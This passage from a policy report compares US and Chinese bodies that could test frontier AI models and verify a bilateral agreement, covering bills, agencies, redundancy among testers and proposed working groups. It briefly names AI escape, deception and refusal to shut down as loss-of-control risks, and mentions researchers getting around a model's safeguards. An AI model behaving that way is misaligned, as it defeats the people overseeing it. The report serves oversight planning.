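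| Stop a training run and punish a breach | None | None for a specific ban; informal pressure through permits |
| Admit foreign inspectors | None; BIS could license access and the Pentagon supply escorts | None; MIIT has the experience and the police can enter sites |
| Check the other side | Intelligence agencies: existing. Inspectors: none | State Security: existing. Inspectors: none |
| Warn of a hidden site and respond | President, through State: existing | Top leaders, through the Foreign Ministry: existing |

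## Should one body be put in charge?

A single body with both expert testers and power over developers could fill many of the gaps that agreements A to C expose. American lawmakers have introduced several bills that would partly create one. For China, most suggestions come from foreign analysts, because Chinese officials say little in public about who should test frontier models. Each option can be judged by whether the body has technical skill, power over developers and access to the top leader, and whether the other country would work with it. It also matters how soon the body could start and whether it would survive a change of government.

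### A department that licenses models

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious bill, which would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute an advanced model, and that the department could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or shut it down. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train such models until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

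These powers would let the United States stop a training run, as agreement C requires. But the pause would last longer if hiring were slow or Congress refused to fund the department. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Trump could still veto the bill, however. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed lapses in January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

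Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to examine the largest developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a duty to report critical safety incidents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

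The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a clear power to hold back a dangerous model, which agreement B needs. The word "imminent" limits that power, because a model that could help design a pathogen may not pose an immediate threat. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft in October. Mehr News, citing Reuters, reported that under the draft Commerce would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model, and no department could suspend one on its own. That would have protected Anthropic from the export control letter of June 2026. Laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hoped for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute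 for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

### A permanent testing centre

Obernolte also wants to write CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports his argument that it is unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency. His *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre better access to the president by including its director in any White House process on AI policy and letting the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

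The bill gives the centre no power to regulate. It also forbids any American government body to regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer has given the centre. This should make developers more open with testers. But it would also write the expertise-authority gap into law, because the export control bureau might be unable to act if a voluntary test showed that a model could help design a pathogen.

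Funding is another weakness. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill also limits the centre to 15 experts hired under special pay rules, and the law would expire after five years.

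For an agreement with China, the clause on foreign partners matters most. It would let the centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in a "foreign adversary". The bill takes its list of adversaries from a defence procurement law that names China. The clause doesn't explicitly ban these exchanges with China, but government lawyers would probably treat it as a ban. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a similar exclusion of China from international work on AI standards. So the lawmakers who most want to strengthen American testing would also make it harder for American testers to work with Chinese ones.

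Congress has tried this before. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China, but the office still took part in talks with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy this way, while Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law. NASA, the American space agency, is under a similar restriction, but later versions let it meet Chinese officials if it certifies in advance that the contact poses no security risk. The same exception in Obernolte's bill would keep CAISI available for talks.

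### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put AI testing in the Energy Department. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the department 90 days to start a programme. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over the weights, code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

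This would solve the American problem of getting unreleased models for agreement B. But the bill would block only developers that refuse to take part, so a company could submit a model, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements, and Congress would then need to pass another law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

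The Energy Department has more scientists than any other candidate. Its 17 national laboratories have over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, an unsuccessful Senate bill. Few of them test frontier models, but the department's National Nuclear Security Administration already does so in secret. The department also builds AI systems for its own research under the Genesis Mission, which Trump began in November 2025. If put in charge, it would therefore have the kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

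The US Energy Department's nuclear weapons work need not rule out contact with China. In 2016 a nuclear security training centre opened in Beijing after years of cooperation between the department and the China Atomic Energy Authority.

### An intelligence lead or a small coordinating office

The National Cyber Director's office made what Asia Society calls "a major power play" to lead on frontier models. Asia Society doubts that the office is suited to that role, because the subject is wider than cybersecurity and the NSA and the Treasury have more influence in Washington. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a large role in assessing models, but does not see an intelligence agency as an obvious participant in the first talks with China.

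Trump has since given the coordinating job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is a lawyer with no background in AI research. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when China still refused complete audit inspections, so he has seen how a dispute with China over inspections works. He also has better access to the president than the head of any testing centre does.

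The difficulty with Clayton's office is that the agencies under him spy on China. A Chinese scientist who discussed test results with his staff could come under suspicion at home. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. Foreign customers of American developers might also worry if an intelligence chief became the main official reviewing the developers' models.

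A small national authority, like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would avoid this problem and let other agencies keep their powers. For AI, the office would need staff on duty day and night, a few testers on loan from CAISI and CISA, and the right to take a dispute to the president after a fixed number of hours. A president could set it up by executive order. Before Clayton's appointment, Asia Society hoped for something similar, a White House AI chief who could serve as a focal point and draw on other agencies' expertise and authority.

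Such an office would suit agreement A, but it could not force a company to give it information. Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed a duty to report dangerous AI incidents to Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Seven days would be much faster than the 29 days OpenAI took in the Medicare case, but too slow if the other country thinks it is under attack.

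### Four possible leads in China

The NDRC, China's planning commission, has the widest contacts among the country's leaders. Sheehan links it to He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang, and describes it as a "super ministry" that attracts talented officials and controls much funding. It is a natural choice to coordinate talks that He Lifeng leads. It would be a weaker choice to judge AI models, because it has few testers and is also responsible for spreading AI through the economy.

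A testing system under the CAC would have the strongest powers, because the CAC already decides which services may be released to the public. The CAC's links to propaganda work may put off American officials, who would not want to help improve political censorship.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT are obvious candidates for the small, empowered group of CnAISDA members that Asia Society favours. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi runs under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is another possibility, though it is not among the members Asia Society lists. Empowering a small group would force China to choose among rivals, which it avoided doing when it set up CnAISDA. Support for the reform could come from an official 2024 text in which the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system". Many observers expected a testing institute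 to follow, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

A new Party commission for AI has no known official sponsor, but the science and technology commission that the Party revived in 2023 is a precedent. An AI commission could settle disputes that ministries of equal rank cannot settle among themselves. It would also need a ministry to serve as its office, which would give the CAC, the NDRC and MOST another role to compete for. Sheehan thinks including Party commissions in the talks would help, because they hold the real power.

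China's officials change even though its ruling party doesn't. He Lifeng will be 72 when the Party holds its next congress, due in autumn 2027, and most Politburo members have retired by that age. An arrangement that depends on his ties with Bessent may end when either man leaves office.

| Option | Technical skill | Power over developers | Access to top leader | Acceptable to the other country | Speed | Survival |
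|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: new department | Would have to hire it | Very strong | Cabinet seat | Probably | Years | Good once in law |
| US: Commerce with private verifiers | Mostly outside government | Strong, but only for imminent risks | Cabinet secretary | Probably | A year or more | Good once in law |
| US: permanent CAISI | Best on general AI risks | None | Better than now | Bill excludes China | Already at work | Five years |
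| US: Energy Department | Best on nuclear risks | Can demand models, not stop bad ones | Cabinet secretary | With difficulty | Months after a law | Seven years |
| US: intelligence lead | Strong on cyber risks | None of its own | Very good | Poor | Already in place | Weak |
| US: small national authority | Borrowed | None | Depends on its head | Good | Weeks | Weak without a law |
| China: NDRC | Little | Indirect | Very good | Good | Weeks | Good |
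| China: CAC | Growing, mainly on content | Strongest | Very good | Mixed | Months | Good |
| China: CnAISDA subset | Best | None yet | Through advisers | Good, except for listed institutes | Months | Uncertain |
| China: Party commission | Borrowed | Through ministries | Best | Mixed | Unclear | Good |

The ratings are this report's own judgements. All the American options with real power over developers need an act of Congress. A president acting alone can create bodies that organise agencies, but those bodies cannot give orders to companies.

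### Why several bodies may be safer than one

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau questioned the usual preference for a single responsible agency. He argued that governments can benefit from duplication for the same reason that engineers give aircraft spare systems. If the parts fail independently, each extra part greatly reduces the risk that the whole system fails.

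Suppose three agencies test every frontier model and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous model in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while a single agency would miss 100. These figures are invented, but a real case fits Landau's argument. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before release, but researchers at Amazon later found a way around its safeguards.

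Independence is hard to achieve. If all three agencies rely on a developer's records and those records are misleading in one case out of 20, the agencies will all miss about 5% of dangerous models, and adding more agencies won't help. More testers also mean more false alarms. If each agency wrongly flags 10% of safe models and any one of them can stop a release, about 27% of safe models will be delayed. Overlap therefore works better for finding dangers than for deciding what to do about them.

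Shared authority also keeps experts in the agencies where they already work. The NNSA has people who can recognise a useful step towards a bomb, and the CDC has people who know how laboratories handle pathogens. A new department would either take those experts, who would then lose daily contact with the rest of their field, or leave them where they were and still depend on other agencies.

Dividing the work among several bodies also limits the damage when one of them gets into political trouble. CAISI lost its chosen director within days in April 2026 and then had to pause its public reports. The NNSA's classified testing did not depend on either decision. If CAISI had been the only tester, the same interference would have affected every kind of test. A single powerful regulator would also be a better target for companies that wanted to influence it.

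These are good reasons to have several testers, but they do not justify leaving it unclear who responds to a foreign government or who decides when testers disagree.

### Coordination without a merger

When responsibility is scattered across agencies, legislators often merge them, but a merger changes who employs people much faster than it changes how they work together. In 2002 Congress put 22 agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security, which opened within months. Twenty years later, Congress's auditors still listed parts of the department's management as high risk.

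*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, describes alternatives to putting one body in charge: duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and supervision by the White House. In 2010, for example, the US environmental and road safety agencies issued joint standards for cars. The environmental agency regulated greenhouse gases and the road safety agency regulated fuel economy, but carmakers could meet both sets of rules with the same fleet.

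A written agreement could have improved the decision on Anthropic's models in June 2026. It might have required BIS to ask CAISI and the NNSA for an opinion before restricting a model, and to explain any disagreement in writing. The two bodies would have had 24 hours to reply. In an emergency, BIS could have acted first and asked for the opinions the next day. BIS would have kept its power, and the public confusion over which body had assessed the risk would have been less likely.

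Courts usually will not enforce agreements between agencies, and new officials can ignore them, so somebody in the White House has to insist that agencies follow them. These agreements also cannot create a power that no agency has. If neither CAISI nor BIS can demand an unreleased model, an agreement between them won't allow either to do so. Coordination could make most of agreement A work, but it would leave the main American gaps in agreements B and C.

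### Working groups on single risks

Talks with China could follow the same approach. Bessent and He Lifeng, or their successors, would lead politically and approve a short list of working groups. Each group would bring together one technical body from each country to work on one risk. Asia Society also expects technical channels between experts under political oversight, and thinks this arrangement will take at least one to two years to emerge.

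| Subject | American body | Chinese body | First product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | CAISI, with advice from the CDC | Shanghai AI Laboratory, with advice from health officials | A shared way to measure how much a model helps a beginner |
| Attacks by AI agents | CISA | CNCERT | A common alert form and a tested list of night contacts |
| Loss of control | CAISI | TC260's working group on AI safety | Shared definitions of escape, deception and refusal to shut down |

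The list leaves out nuclear risks because so much of the testing is secret. Biology is easier, since neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen and much of the method can be public. Biology testing would still need care, because a detailed list of test questions could show an attacker which steps are hardest.

The biology group would first have to agree on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps people. Testers can give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task, letting one group use the model and the other only a search engine. Suppose 20% of beginners succeed with the search engine and 40% with the model. Among biology students, the success rate might rise only from 70% to 75%. If American testers recruited beginners and Chinese testers recruited students, they would report very different dangers from the same model. The group would therefore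 have to agree on who counts as a beginner, which task to use and how long volunteers get. It could start from NIST's draft guidance on uplift, published in November 2026.

Under existing law, the groups could compare public methods, test models that anyone can download, agree on terms, rehearse an alert and write down where they disagree. They could also decide which official on each side must be told of a dangerous finding within a day. The political leads should set a deadline for each product and close any group that keeps missing its deadlines, because the cybercrime and maritime dialogues show how easily talks can produce nothing but meetings.

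The groups could not make a developer submit a model, delay a release or promise inspections. BIS or the CAC would still have to act on any finding by the biology group, under powers that do not clearly cover the case. If Congress passes Obernolte's bill with its current clause on foreign adversaries, CAISI may have to leave two of the three groups.
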